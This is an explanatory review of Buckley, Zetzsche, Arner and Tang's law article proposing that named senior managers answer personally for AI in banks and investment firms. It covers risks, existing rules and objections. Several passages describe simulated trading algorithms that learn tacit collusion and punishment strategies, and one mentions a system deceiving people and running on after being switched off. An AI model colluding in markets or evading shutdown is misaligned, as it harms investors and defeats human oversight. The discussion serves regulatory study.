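# "Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance: Putting the Human in the Loop" (Buckley, Zetzsche, Arner and Tang, 2021)

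## What is the article, and which rules did it start from?

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2021), by Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues, is a law article in the *Sydney Law Review* about who should be held responsible when an AI system in a bank, insurer or investment firm causes harm. The authors argue that supervisors, the public bodies that license and inspect financial firms, cannot control such systems well from outside. They want the law to make named senior managers personally responsible for these systems, so that nobody can escape liability by claiming that no human could understand them.

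All four authors work in law faculties. Ross Buckley, of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, lists his subjects in UNSW's *Scientia Professor Ross Buckley* as the future of money, financial technology and consumers' rights over their data. Dirk Zetzsche holds the University of Luxembourg's ADA Chair in Financial Law (Inclusive Finance), whose research covers investment funds, financial technology, sustainable finance and wider access to financial services. Douglas Arner, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, works on financial regulation and directed the university's Asian Institute of International Financial Law when the article appeared. Brian Tang, also there, founded LITE Lab, a law and technology programme, and works on AI ethics and governance, legal technology and blockchain law. By Buckley's account, he, Arner and Zetzsche have advised or worked with governments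 and regulators in 62 countries over the past decade. In keeping with that background, the article proposes extending rules that supervisors already use and leaves private lawsuits over AI to other writers.

### Two versions

Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues (2020) set out the argument in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a working paper with the article's subtitle, which they posted on SSRN, an online archive for research papers, a year before the journal published the article. The two texts are easy to confuse. Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues summarised the working paper on an Oxford law blog in *Regulating AI in Finance*, which has nearly the same title as the later article. The University of Hong Kong also carries both texts in its research paper series, and Buckley, Arner and Zetzsche (2023) reused the article's main title, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, for a book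 chapter.

| | Working paper | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Artificial Intelligence in Finance: Putting the Human in the Loop | Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance: Putting the Human in the Loop |
| Order of authors | Zetzsche, Arner, Buckley, Tang | Buckley, Zetzsche, Arner, Tang |
| Date | 1 February 2020; online from 3 March 2020 | March 2021 |
| Length | 50 pages | 39 pages (volume 43(1), pages 43 to 81) |
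| Risks | data, financial stability, cybersecurity, ethics | the same four, and law |
| Tools, in order | review committees, due diligence, explainability | due diligence, explainability, review committees |
| Objections answered | three | five |

The new section on legal risk draws on events after the working paper, including the 2020 penalties against the banks Westpac and Citigroup for failures in their systems. The revision left an inconsistency, because later in the article the authors still count four core risks and omit legal risk.

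The new order of the tools matters more. The working paper began with review committees, independent expert panels that only advise a firm on its AI. The article puts them last, after two duties that a responsible manager must meet. One is due diligence, a full check of an AI and its data before the firm buys or uses it. The other is explainability, the requirement that somebody can explain what the AI does and what its limits and risks are.

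The authors also relaxed two technical requirements. In 2020 they wanted explanations detailed enough for someone to rebuild the code, and an off switch in every AI used in finance. A year later they made both depend on an assessment of risk and impact. They also dropped a passage conceding that personal responsibility fails when a system is intelligent enough to deceive people and keep running after its developers switch it off. The later text is more practical, but the concession was worth keeping.

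Three of the objections are new in the article: managers will not rein in AI that makes money, AI systems may collude with one another, and senior people in finance are too timid about technology to demand what they need from it. The reply about start-ups, previously separate, became part of the answer on innovation.

### The black box and the loop

Buckley and colleagues use "black box problem" to mean the risk that an AI produces bad results which people fail to foresee or notice, either because they don't understand its inner workings or because it runs without their supervision. This definition covers more than the opacity of neural networks. Even a credit formula that is easy to understand poses the problem if it rejects applicants and nobody reviews the rejections.

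The term "black box" also has legal significance. In their introduction, the authors describe results for which, arguably, only the AI may be responsible. Fines and professional bans have little effect on an algorithm, so in practice no one would answer for such a result. They therefore treat the black box as a possible legal defence and set out to remove it.

The argument also relies on a distinction between external and internal governance. External governance is control of a firm by outside supervisors, who license, inspect and punish. Internal governance is the firm's own control of its business through its board, managers, procedures and committees. The authors want supervisors to keep their external powers but use them mainly to set the standard that firms' internal controls must meet.

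"Human in the loop" often means a person who reviews or approves individual decisions. Zetzsche and colleagues report a 2019 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, in which firms named human-in-the-loop mechanisms, along with alert systems, as their most common safeguards against faulty models. The authors use the phrase differently, for a person or group who answers for what the AI does. A head of lending can be in the loop in this sense without ever seeing a loan application, while a clerk who approves every application may be outside it if the law holds somebody else responsible. The article includes some defence of human review, but its proposal is based on liability.

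### Why finance

Buckley and colleagues give several reasons why AI spread early in finance. The industry has long collected structured data such as share prices, and has held them in standard digital form since the 1970s. AI also does best where rules are fixed and goals are clear, as in chess or Go, and they see much of finance as similar. An investor in shares, for example, aims for profit, works within set trading rules and has masses of data to learn from. Financial firms also earn enough to hire very able people, and any advantage those people find pays off quickly.

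The comparison with board games is limited because a chess program faces one opponent under fixed rules, while a trading program faces many opponents whose behaviour changes in response to its own. Buckley et al. list this difficulty among the risks of AI.

The article's adoption figures are now dated, but they show the situation it addressed. The European Central Bank reported in February 2019 that algorithmic trading accounted for around 70% of orders in some markets. In the British survey of October 2019, two-thirds of the 106 regulated firms that replied already used machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data. A Hong Kong survey of the same year found that 89% of banks had adopted AI applications or planned to. These figures measure different things, since trading algorithms include simple programs that don't learn, and the Hong Kong figure combines current use with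 plans. Together they support the modest claim that AI had become common in large financial firms before regulators had written much about it.

### The rules as they stood in early 2021

What regulators and governments had written by then was mostly lists of principles. Buckley and colleagues trace the run of them to a committee of the British House of Lords in late 2017, and call one later text the most influential: the recommendation on AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, adopted in May 2019. It contains five principles, which the working paper gives more fully than the article:

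- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- Its design should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as a way for humans to intervene.
- People should be able to understand outcomes that rest on AI, and to challenge them.
- Systems should work robustly, securely and safely throughout their lives, under continual assessment of their risks.
- Organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate AI should be accountable for its proper functioning.

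The G20 group of large economies endorsed principles drawn from this list in June 2019, and the US Chamber of Commerce called on American businesses to follow it. Australia's government and two Chinese bodies published their own lists that year. The OECD's accountability principle is the closest to the article's proposal, but it spreads accountability across everyone involved in the system and gives a supervisor no way to tell which person in a bank is accountable.

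Data protection law went further because it is binding. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Zetzsche and colleagues list three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. They add that the person can insist on human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. For example, if a bank lets software refuse a mortgage, the applicant can ask for a person to review the decision.

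Scholars dispute whether the bank must also explain its decision. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the regulation contains no right to an explanation of automated decisions. Buckley and colleagues agree in a single clause, but the point deserved more discussion. Customers who may contest a refusal will struggle to do so if they cannot learn the reasons for it, and the explainability that the authors want from managers would be one way to provide those reasons. Article 22 is also narrower than their proposal. It protects individuals from decisions about themselves, so it does not cover an algorithm that trades bonds or sets a bank's risk limits. It provides for a human to review a single decision rather than to be responsible for the system.

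In March 2018, the three European Supervisory Authorities, one each for banking, securities markets, and insurance and pensions, reported on Big Data, in which they included AI. They concluded that existing legislation could deal with the risks, even where lawmakers had not had such technology in mind, and they recommended no new laws. They read existing duties as applying to the new tools. According to Zetzsche and colleagues, a firm must keep records good enough to reconstruct what its tools did. It must also manage the conflict of interest that arises when a flawed tool favours the firm over its clients, and the rules on outsourcing still apply when an outside provider runs the technology. The authorities also encouraged firms, as good practice, to balance automated decisions with human intervention.

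The working paper includes a criticism that is not in the published article. Its authors found it remarkable that the European supervisors had not stressed that regulators may lack the means to monitor self-learning algorithms, or that the qualifications and responsibility of senior managers bear on AI. These two points make up the authors' own argument, and nothing in the published article shows as plainly where they thought existing law fell short.

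Outside the EU institutions, individual regulators wrote guidance specifically for AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued its FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency) in November 2018. A year later it announced Veritas, a project with financial firms to turn the principles into something a firm can check. Its first phase developed fairness measures for customer marketing and credit scoring, and by January 2021 a second phase had begun on the other three principles. In a separate framework, Singapore's data protection commission asks organisations to decide, based on the risk they accept, whether a human should be in the loop, over it or out of it. In July 2019 De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, published a discussion paper proposing six principles under the acronym SAFEST (soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills and transparency).

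The Hong Kong Monetary Authority followed in November 2019 with twelve principles for banks. Buckley and colleagues say there are twelve but list only eleven, including staff expertise, data quality, model testing, oversight of outside vendors and plans for failure. The missing principle, which appears in the working paper, is that boards and senior managers should appreciate that "they remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". It supports the authors' proposal better than anything in the article's survey.

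Of these texts, only the GDPR and the European directives on payments, securities markets and insurance were binding, and lawmakers had written those for data in general or for finance. The texts about AI itself were recommendations, principles and discussion papers. Zetzsche and colleagues argued that guidance from a financial supervisor becomes "law de facto, if not in form", because a firm cannot easily defy the authority that supervises it. That is convincing for the Hong Kong principles, which a bank's own supervisor addressed to it, but much less so for an OECD recommendation or a Dutch paper that invited comment. Even the Hong Kong text refers to the board and senior management only as bodies and does not single out an individual. Several countries' financial laws already had rules that did, though not for AI in particular. When the article appeared, IOSCO, the international body of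 securities regulators, had only consulted on whether to extend the idea to AI.

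## What risks does it see in financial AI, and why does it doubt outside supervision?

Supervisors in early 2021 had many principles for AI but few binding rules. Buckley and colleagues doubt that stricter outside supervision would have solved the problem. Their reasons start with the risks, which they group under data, financial stability, cybersecurity, law and ethics. Opacity makes all five worse, though it has no heading of its own. People who cannot see how a system reaches its results will struggle to find bias in its data, check a supplier's product or prove who was at fault.

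### Data risks

An AI system learns from past records, so it repeats any flaws in them. A lender might, for instance, judge applicants by how regularly they use their phones. Members of a religion who put their phones away one day a week would look unreliable, even though the system had no data on religion.

People can also set up a system badly. In 2019 it emerged that Deutsche Bank had been running its checks for financial crime with two wrongly defined parameters since 2010, which may have let suspicious transactions through. This was a configuration error, and nothing in the paper suggests that the software used machine learning.

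The paper also classes herding as a data risk, because it treats an AI's decisions as part of how the AI uses data. Firms with similar models interpret a market signal the same way and sell at the same time. The price falls, other programs react, and a "flash crash" may follow within milliseconds. Price limits and stop-loss orders can contain some of the damage, but they cost money, and stop-loss orders add to the selling in a falling market.

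Flash crashes are evidence of herding, but even simple trading programs can cause them. There is less evidence of herding among newer AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that such agents could amplify volatility if many respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) presents a model in which the danger depends on how alike the agents are, how directly their decisions become trades and how much supervisors can see. Gong tested only how markets reacted to announcements about AI agents, and says this does not validate the model.

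### Do trading algorithms collude?

Buckley and colleagues worry more about coordinated trading than uncoordinated trading. Self-learning programs might learn to manipulate prices together because cooperation is more profitable than competition, even without any agreement between their owners. They call this tacit collusion and consider it likely in financial markets. Their evidence is a 2017 law review article by Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, which is about AI and price setting rather than stock trading.

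*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) later simulated a market in which several speculators know an asset's true value. The other participants are "noise traders", who buy and sell at random; investors who respond to the price without knowing the asset's value; and a market maker, who sets the price. A speculator who trades heavily pushes the price towards the true value, which reduces all the speculators' profits. They all earn more if they all hold back.

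Each speculator was a Q-learning program, a simple kind of AI that learns by trial and error. It keeps an estimate of what each possible order earns and revises the estimate after every trade. Leaving aside the value of later trades, the revision works like this:

new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × latest result

Here *a* is the forgetting rate, the weight placed on the program's latest experience. The programs could not communicate, and their only information was the previous period's asset values and prices. They still earned more than they would have under competition, in two different ways.

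One route to collusion appeared where there was little random trading and prices tracked value loosely. The programs learned to trade cautiously as long as the price stayed near its expected level. When it strayed too far, they traded aggressively, which cut profits for all. The prospect of that punishment kept each program trading cautiously, much as it might in a human cartel.

In markets with more random trading or more efficient prices, the programs learned no such threat. They traded cautiously because unlucky losses had pushed their estimates of aggressive trading too low, which the study calls "artificial stupidity". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program values an aggressive order at 20 and a cautious one at 10, and then an unlucky aggressive trade loses 100. With a forgetting rate of 0.1, the estimate for the aggressive order drops to 8. The program switches to the cautious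 order and, once it stops experimenting, never corrects the estimate. With a rate of 0.01, the estimate would have dropped only to 18.8, and the program would have kept choosing the aggressive order. When every program makes the same mistake, they all trade cautiously and profit from it.

Dou and colleagues present the experiment as a qualitative proof of concept, so it doesn't measure how much real traders might gain. All their programs used the same algorithm with the same settings. They argue that this similarity helps collusion but isn't necessary for it, and that real firms' programs could become similar if they are built on similar underlying models.

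The idea began in research on shop-style pricing, which gives it mixed support. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews that literature and reports substantial evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices in practice. It also notes that most experiments involve only two firms with identical algorithms, although theory and laboratory work suggest that collusion gets harder as firms are added. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced programs built on neural networks reached collusive strategies faster than Q-learning in some runs. Whether companies' algorithms learn this way outside the laboratory is still an open question.

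Researchers also disagree about the punishment. In the standard test, they force one program to undercut the other and watch both prices drop and then climb back. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced this pattern in programs that had trained together. They then switched learning off and paired programs from separate training runs, to test whether the apparent punishment was a real strategy or a habit that two partners had formed. As their title indicates, they doubt that it deters anyone. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) addresses a further complication for trading programs that must sell a holding by a deadline. As the holding shrinks and the deadline nears, a program has less to gain from cheating and its rival has less time to retaliate.

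Some critics, such as Brown (2025) in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, reject the word "collusion", arguing that it requires agreement or intent, both of which Dou and colleagues rule out. The finding of higher profits still stands, but the objection matters for the law. If no rule forbids programs from trading cautiously at the same time, a firm and its managers have no breach to answer for. The 2021 prediction has much better support now than when it was made, though the support comes from simulations and not from live financial markets.

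### Stability and cybersecurity

The threat to financial stability comes largely from suppliers. Buckley and colleagues draw on a 2017 report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system. Large AI suppliers have advantages of scale, so a few may serve most of the industry, and some fall outside financial supervision. If many banks rented the same fraud detection model, one faulty update could block legitimate payments at all of them at once.

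British surveys also show this dependence. In 2024, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that outside suppliers provided a third of firms' AI applications, up from 17% in 2022. The top three suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports from the next survey that 53% of the systems that matter most to firms used outside AI. The one-third and 53% figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend, but the later figure shows that firms also depend on outside suppliers for important systems.

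Official concern has grown accordingly. Gong lists several analyses, including one by the Financial Stability Board in 2024, that warn of reliance on suppliers, models that behave alike, weak governance and cyberattacks. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI, the most capable models, "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

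The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) gives the fullest of these warnings. The Financial Policy Committee says that advances in AI agents and openly available models are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to stability, and are tying firms together through common technologies and providers. It also found that the UK financial system had so far been resilient. Firms share these risks, which is a difficulty for a proposal built on responsibility within each firm, because a manager who drops a bad supplier cannot stop other banks from using it.

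Suppliers are also a cybersecurity problem, because an attack on one can reach all its customers. The authors use the term "techrisk" for the risk that arises from finance's dependence on technology. They worry, for example, that an attacker could set off a crisis by feeding false signals to trading programs, and they note that many AI systems have never been tested in crisis conditions. They recommend more in-house expertise, arrangements for firms to help one another quickly, and national and international systems for sharing information.

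British authorities have since moved in that direction, mostly through advice. In October 2025 they published the Bank of England's *Effective practices* (2025), on how firms respond to cyberattacks and recover from them. In May 2026 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement calling frontier AI models a "step-change in capability" (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026). They also told firms to consider automated defences that could keep pace with AI-driven attacks (FCA, 2026).

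In November 2026 the Bank, its supervisory arm and the FCA warned in a joint paper that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack that exploits it. The practices they set out are not binding, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). They are separate from the guidance on preparing for attacks that the regulators proposed that month, which Investment Week reported in *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise* (2026). The Bank also plans to add threats from frontier AI to its 2027 test of how firms cope with disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That test addresses only part of the concern raised in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, since it covers cyberattacks on firms and not how the firms' own AI would behave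 in a market panic.

### Law and ethics

Legal risk arises in two ways. Courts usually ask who caused a harm and what damage followed, and both are hard to establish when a developer, a supplier and a bank have all contributed to a system. Banks also use software, increasingly with AI in it, to comply with the law, and a fault in that software can repeat the same breach in every transaction.

Westpac, an Australian bank, is the authors' main example. They attribute its 23 million breaches of financial crime law over five years largely to poor risk management, including several programming faults that left suspicious transfers unreported. In 2020 a federal court confirmed a penalty of A$1.3 billion, the largest civil penalty in Australian history. That year a US banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also fined Citigroup US$400 million and ordered it to improve its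 internal technology.

As the paper describes them, the Westpac, Citigroup and Deutsche Bank cases did not involve self-learning AI. People caused the damage by configuring ordinary software wrongly or failing to check it. The cases do show that banks can overlook faults for years, and AI may well make such faults harder to find. They are weaker evidence against outside supervision, because public authorities brought the actions against Westpac and Citigroup and won large penalties. The cases better fit Magnuson's argument in *Artificial Financial Intelligence* (2019) that the main danger of AI in finance is that it magnifies human error. People give opaque results more weight than they deserve, and a small mistake can move markets in which everyone is trying to predict everyone else. If Magnuson is right, there is good reason to hold people responsible whether or not the software is self-learning.

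The ethical risks arise because an algorithm has no values of its own. Buckley and colleagues imagine an algorithm that learns that consumers sue far more often than institutions do. It steers away from consumers to avoid lawsuits, and they lose access to a service although nobody decided to exclude them. The authors also fear that AI will nudge clients into unsuitable products, and that staff who rely on it will lose the skills they need to challenge it. Their examples here are mostly hypothetical or come from outside finance, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to produce anti-Semitic and misogynistic messages within 16 hours.

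### Three underlying causes

The authors trace all these risks to three causes, which they take from earlier work by Zetzsche and Luca Enriques on technology in company management:

- **Information asymmetry:** suppliers often understand an algorithm far better than the firms that buy it or the supervisors who inspect those firms, and they have commercial reasons not to explain it fully.
- **Data dependency:** the same system can treat people differently when it works from different data, so a test on one set of records may not hold for another.
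- **Interdependency:** AI systems react to one another, with results that nobody would find by examining any one of them alone.

This shorter list shifts the argument from what can go wrong to why a supervisor may fail to notice it. The causes explain some risks better than others. Interdependency clearly explains herding, and data explains the phone example, but a parameter can be set wrongly at a bank without any of the three causes. Interdependency also limits what a firm can learn about its own AI, so it is a reason to doubt internal control as well as outside supervision.

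### Five doubts about outside supervision

Licensing is the paper's clearest example of the limits of outside supervision. A firm that seeks a licence for a business built on AI must explain how the system works, how it protects clients, how much capital backs it and what happens if it fails. One possible response to the risks of AI is to license the system itself, but a system that keeps learning can soon differ from the one the supervisor approved. Suppose a supervisor approves a lender's credit model in June. The model keeps learning from every repayment and default, and by September it gives income and debt different weights and rejects people whom the approved version would have accepted.

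The lender could switch off the learning and lose its benefits, or it could apply for approval again after each change. But developers may alter a program almost daily, and approval is slow and expensive, so many small improvements would not be worth another application. This argument is weaker for a model that developers train once and leave fixed until the next version, because a supervisor could approve each version.

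Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, see a similar weakness in existing rules on financial models, which rely on one-time validation followed by periodic reviews. In 2021 Buckley and colleagues knew of no software that could monitor a self-learning AI's conduct, but Kurshan and colleagues propose that regulators run such software themselves and use anonymised data from many firms to look for collusion or instability. The scheme is still a proposal, with a case study on spoofing, the use of fake orders to mislead other traders. If it worked, supervisors could see market-wide patterns that no single firm's manager can.

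The authors also have little confidence in regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under relaxed rules, because performance there is a poor guide to performance in the real world. Some of the lessons in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) come from its AI Live Testing scheme, which runs alongside a sandbox. Live testing partly answers the authors' objection, but a system can still change after the test ends.

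The second example concerns outsourcing. Financial rules require firms to monitor crucial suppliers more closely, but the authors expected firms to run more AI in-house, where those rules do not apply. The British surveys show little sign of such a shift. One way to cover in-house AI would be to make the algorithm a limited legal person with its own capital, and shut it down automatically once claims had used up that capital. The authors object that nobody could set the right amount of capital for a system whose limits are unclear. They say supervisors have cheaper options, such as requiring firms to report their AI and its losses, and then restricting or banning it. That is sensible, but it relies a good deal on the outside supervision they doubt.

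Next they ask whether an AI could hold a senior post. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital fund announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. Some countries' laws may allow this, at least if the seat belongs to a company that exists only to house the AI. The authors would accept an AI for routine tasks, but probably with a human majority on the board. They think it would make a poor compliance officer, because financial law relies on words such as "fair" and "reasonable" whose meaning depends on context. This is a good reason to keep AI out of such posts but hardly a reason to doubt supervisors, who could refuse to approve the appointment.

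Fitness tests for managers pose a smaller problem. EU authorities expect a manager to have at least three years of executive experience, but an AI expert may have spent those years at a software or e-commerce company. Supervisors can change that requirement, and according to the paper, many have already adapted their licensing requirements for financial technology firms.

Sanctions are a more serious difficulty. To punish a firm or its staff, a supervisor usually has to prove negligence or intent. With an opaque system, the supervisor may be unable to establish what the AI did or what its limits were, let alone whether somebody should have foreseen the result. This difficulty of proof would also protect managers, unless the law set out in advance what a careful manager must do. Punishing the AI instead would achieve nothing. The paper suggests that supervisors might let firms correct failures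 without blame, encourage them to cooperate in detecting problems early, and require explanations where the risk justifies them.

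## How would personal responsibility put a human in the loop?

A supervisor who cannot establish what an AI did will struggle to prove that anybody was at fault. Buckley and colleagues therefore want the law to specify, before anything goes wrong, which manager is responsible for an AI and what that manager has to do about it. Personal responsibility regimes, which several countries introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, already make named senior people responsible for areas of a firm's business and can penalise them for failures there. Buckley and colleagues would extend these regimes explicitly to AI and add three tools that spell out the manager's duties.

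### The British regime, step by step

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) has covered banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and asset managers, among others, since December 2019. The FCA's *SYSC 23.3 Overview of the senior managers and certification regime* lists its parts. For a senior manager they work roughly like this:

1. The firm checks that the candidate is fit and proper for the post and applies to a regulator for approval. After the appointment it repeats its own check every year.
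2. With the application, the firm submits a statement of responsibilities, a document that sets out what this manager is in charge of. It must update the statement after any significant change.
3. Once in post, the manager must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules in that area. Managers may delegate, but they must choose a suitable person and make sure the work gets done.
4. If the firm breaks a rule anyway, the regulator can penalise the manager, for example with a fine or a ban.

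The last step has conditions, which are set out in *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* (2020), a part of the Financial Services and Markets Act, as it stood just before the article came out. The regulator has to show that the firm broke a relevant requirement, that the person was at the time a senior manager responsible for the activity, and that they did not take the steps one could reasonably expect of someone in their position. If a bank's lending model breaks the rules, the regulator can see from the statement of responsibilities whose conduct to examine, but it still has to show that this conduct fell short. The regulator can also penalise a manager who personally breaks one of the regime's conduct rules, such as those requiring integrity and due care, even if the firm has broken no rule.

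The regime also covers less senior staff. Firms must certify each year that employees in certain roles are fit for them, and the conduct rules apply to nearly all staff. People responsible for algorithmic trading need such a certificate, and the FCA expects a firm's management body to identify the senior manager in charge of it. So for algorithmic trading, the UK already had much of what the authors want for AI in general.

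### Other versions of the same idea

Buckley and colleagues describe four more regimes as they stood when they wrote:

| | Who is responsible | Main duties | Position in early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | "Accountable persons" at banks | Act with honesty and care, deal openly with the regulator, take reasonable steps to protect the bank's standing | In force since July 2018 for large banks and July 2019 for smaller ones; the government planned to widen it |
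| Hong Kong | At securities firms, at least one manager for each of eight core functions, including IT | Manage the function's risks and maintain standards of conduct | In force since 2016 |
| Singapore | Senior managers of core functions, whatever their title or location | Answer for their staff and for the conduct of the business | Guidelines issued in September 2020, to take effect a year later |
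| EU | The management body and the heads of functions such as risk and compliance | Set and oversee strategy, risk and internal controls | Guidelines since 2017; a proposed law would make the management body accountable for technology risk |

Hong Kong's personal responsibility rules are the easiest to extend to AI, because they already require someone to be in charge of IT. The EU's are the hardest, because its proposed law makes the management body accountable as a whole, so a supervisor would not necessarily be able to identify one responsible person.

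*The use of artificial intelligence and machine learning by market intermediaries*, IOSCO's consultation report of June 2020, offers the closest support for the article's argument. Its first proposed measure is that regulators should consider requiring firms to designate senior managers to oversee the development, testing, use and monitoring of AI. A suitably senior person with the right skills should also sign off each system before its first use and after any substantial update. Buckley and colleagues say this runs "precisely along the lines" of their own argument. That slightly overstates the agreement, because IOSCO asked regulators only to consider the measure, its guidance was not binding, and it let a group of people give the sign-off. IOSCO published its final guidance in September 2021, after the article appeared (IOSCO (2021)).

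Firms' reports to IOSCO are at least as useful to the paper's argument as IOSCO's own proposals. Most firms oversaw AI through their existing procedures, and few saw a need to change them. Many had no compliance staff with the programming background to challenge a machine learning model. Some kept such poor records that their compliance teams had only a limited view of which business functions relied on AI, and a regulator could hardly expect a manager to answer for a system the firm had lost track of.

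### The three tools, applied to one credit model

The earlier example of phone-based credit scoring is a good test of the three tools, though the paper does not return to it when presenting them.

In an invented example, the model lowers the score of any applicant who uses a phone on fewer than 90% of days. Someone who turns the phone off one day a week uses it on 86% of days and gets a lower score. Someone who turns it off for a two-week holiday each year uses it on 96% of days and keeps the same score, although neither habit makes a person a worse borrower.

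Due diligence comes first. "Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance" proposes that it include a map of the AI's data sets that covers bias, gaps and quality. The head of lending, or whoever the statement of responsibilities names, would have to find out that the model uses phone records, what it takes from them and whom that might disadvantage. The last of these is hard to establish because the bank probably holds no record of its applicants' religion, so it cannot simply compare refusal rates across religious groups. It could instead test the model on pairs of made-up applicants who are identical except that one has a phone that goes silent every Saturday. IOSCO also warns that variables that are harmless on their own can cause bias in combination, and wants firms to analyse a system's outputs as well as its data.

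Explainability applies for as long as the model is in use. The supplier or the bank's data scientists would explain the phone variable to the head of lending, who would have to be able to explain it to the regulator. A rejected applicant needs a different explanation, one that tells her that her weekly gaps counted against her, so that she can object. "Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance" mentions customers as a possible audience, but its firm recommendation concerns managers and regulators. A bank could therefore follow that recommendation without telling the applicant why she was refused.

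The third tool is an independent review committee with members from several disciplines. One of them might notice that the gaps fall on the same day each week, which a data scientist had missed. The committee could then recommend dropping the variable, but the bank would be free to refuse. In the article's examples from outside finance, Axon, which makes police body cameras, accepted its ethics board's advice to keep face recognition out of them for the time being, while Google disbanded one of its review boards after disagreements. Buckley et al. also say that financial regulators should create the committees, although their examples are panels that companies set up for themselves. They don't settle who would choose the members, which matters a good deal for the committees' independence.

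If the bank uses the model and it turns out to discriminate, the bank is responsible for any breach. The head of lending is personally responsible if the regulator can show a failure to take reasonable steps. The regulator could well show this if nobody had asked what the phone data measured. The case is less clear if the lending department relied on a check by the IT department, and each had its own senior manager. Buckley and colleagues recommend making one person responsible for technology, which helps with system failures. For this model, it could create a dispute over whether the fault lay in the software or in the decision to base lending on phone habits.

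### Five difficulties

The authors raise five difficulties with their own proposal. The most basic is that managers may be no better than supervisors at controlling AI. They reply that firms already have controls, such as internal reports, risk limits, budgets for code and data, and pay. A manager who faces a penalty will have good reason to improve them, and an off switch can deal with a system that misbehaves. But incentives do not create expertise, and an off switch helps only once somebody has noticed the problem. It would have stopped Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the authors' example, but the phone model could turn people down unnoticed for years. A better reply is that a manager can refuse to buy a system that nobody can explain, or insist on a simpler one, which supervisors can rarely do.

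A manager may not want to refuse a system that makes money. Buckley and colleagues compare this with the years before 2008, when senior managers found structured finance hard to understand but had little reason to stop selling it. They concede that their proposal does not change the profit motive, and rely on the fear of personal penalties to offset it. Whether that fear is enough depends on how likely the penalties are. To take an invented example, if a manager earns an extra £300,000 from a risky model and faces a 5% chance of a £1 million fine, the expected fine is only £50,000. The article gives no real figures, and it cites no case in which one of these regimes penalised a manager over technology. A ban would deter managers more than a fine, since it ends a career.

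Buckley and colleagues' reply on tacit collusion is the weakest of the five. They endorse three suggestions from the World Economic Forum: limiting what AI systems communicate to justifiable business purposes, ensuring their decisions have valid business reasons, and having humans oversee them. They admit that this may not be enough when collusion is very profitable, and then rely on personal responsibility. But the simulated traders of Dou and colleagues learned to trade less aggressively without communicating, and each cautious order had a good business reason. The SMCR would not help much either. If the trading breaks no rule, the manager has no breach to prevent, and a regulator would have to show that the manager personally broke a conduct rule.

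Personal responsibility could also deter too much. Good managers might avoid AI altogether, or leave the job to less thoughtful people. Buckley et al. suggest rewards for good conduct, continuing education, and a mixture of collective and individual duties. They do not say what the rewards would be, and they acknowledge that individual duties give managers less reason to keep an eye on one another, while collective duties may deter too much. They are more concrete about start-ups, where a regulator could accept a board whose members together have the necessary financial and technical experience, as long as anyone with an individual responsibility has the expertise for it.

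Finally, Buckley and his co-authors have seen senior people in finance, including at major Australian banks, accept assurances from AI developers that they would not accept from other suppliers. They want buyers to be more confident, and recommend seven questions by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, including whether a system works in new parts of the real world, whether something simpler would do as well, and whether it can recognise when its answers may be unreliable. The evidence is anecdotal, but this is the most practical of their replies. If the bank had asked whether a simpler model would do as well, it might have dropped the phone data at the start.

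### Does the black box defence disappear?

Buckley and his co-authors promise in their abstract to eliminate the black box as a defence to liability, but write in their conclusion that due diligence and explainability will be "key to a personal defence". They also write that if a culture of due diligence does not develop, the individual and the board will remain responsible for any harm. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a manager who is responsible for any harm could not use due diligence as a defence.

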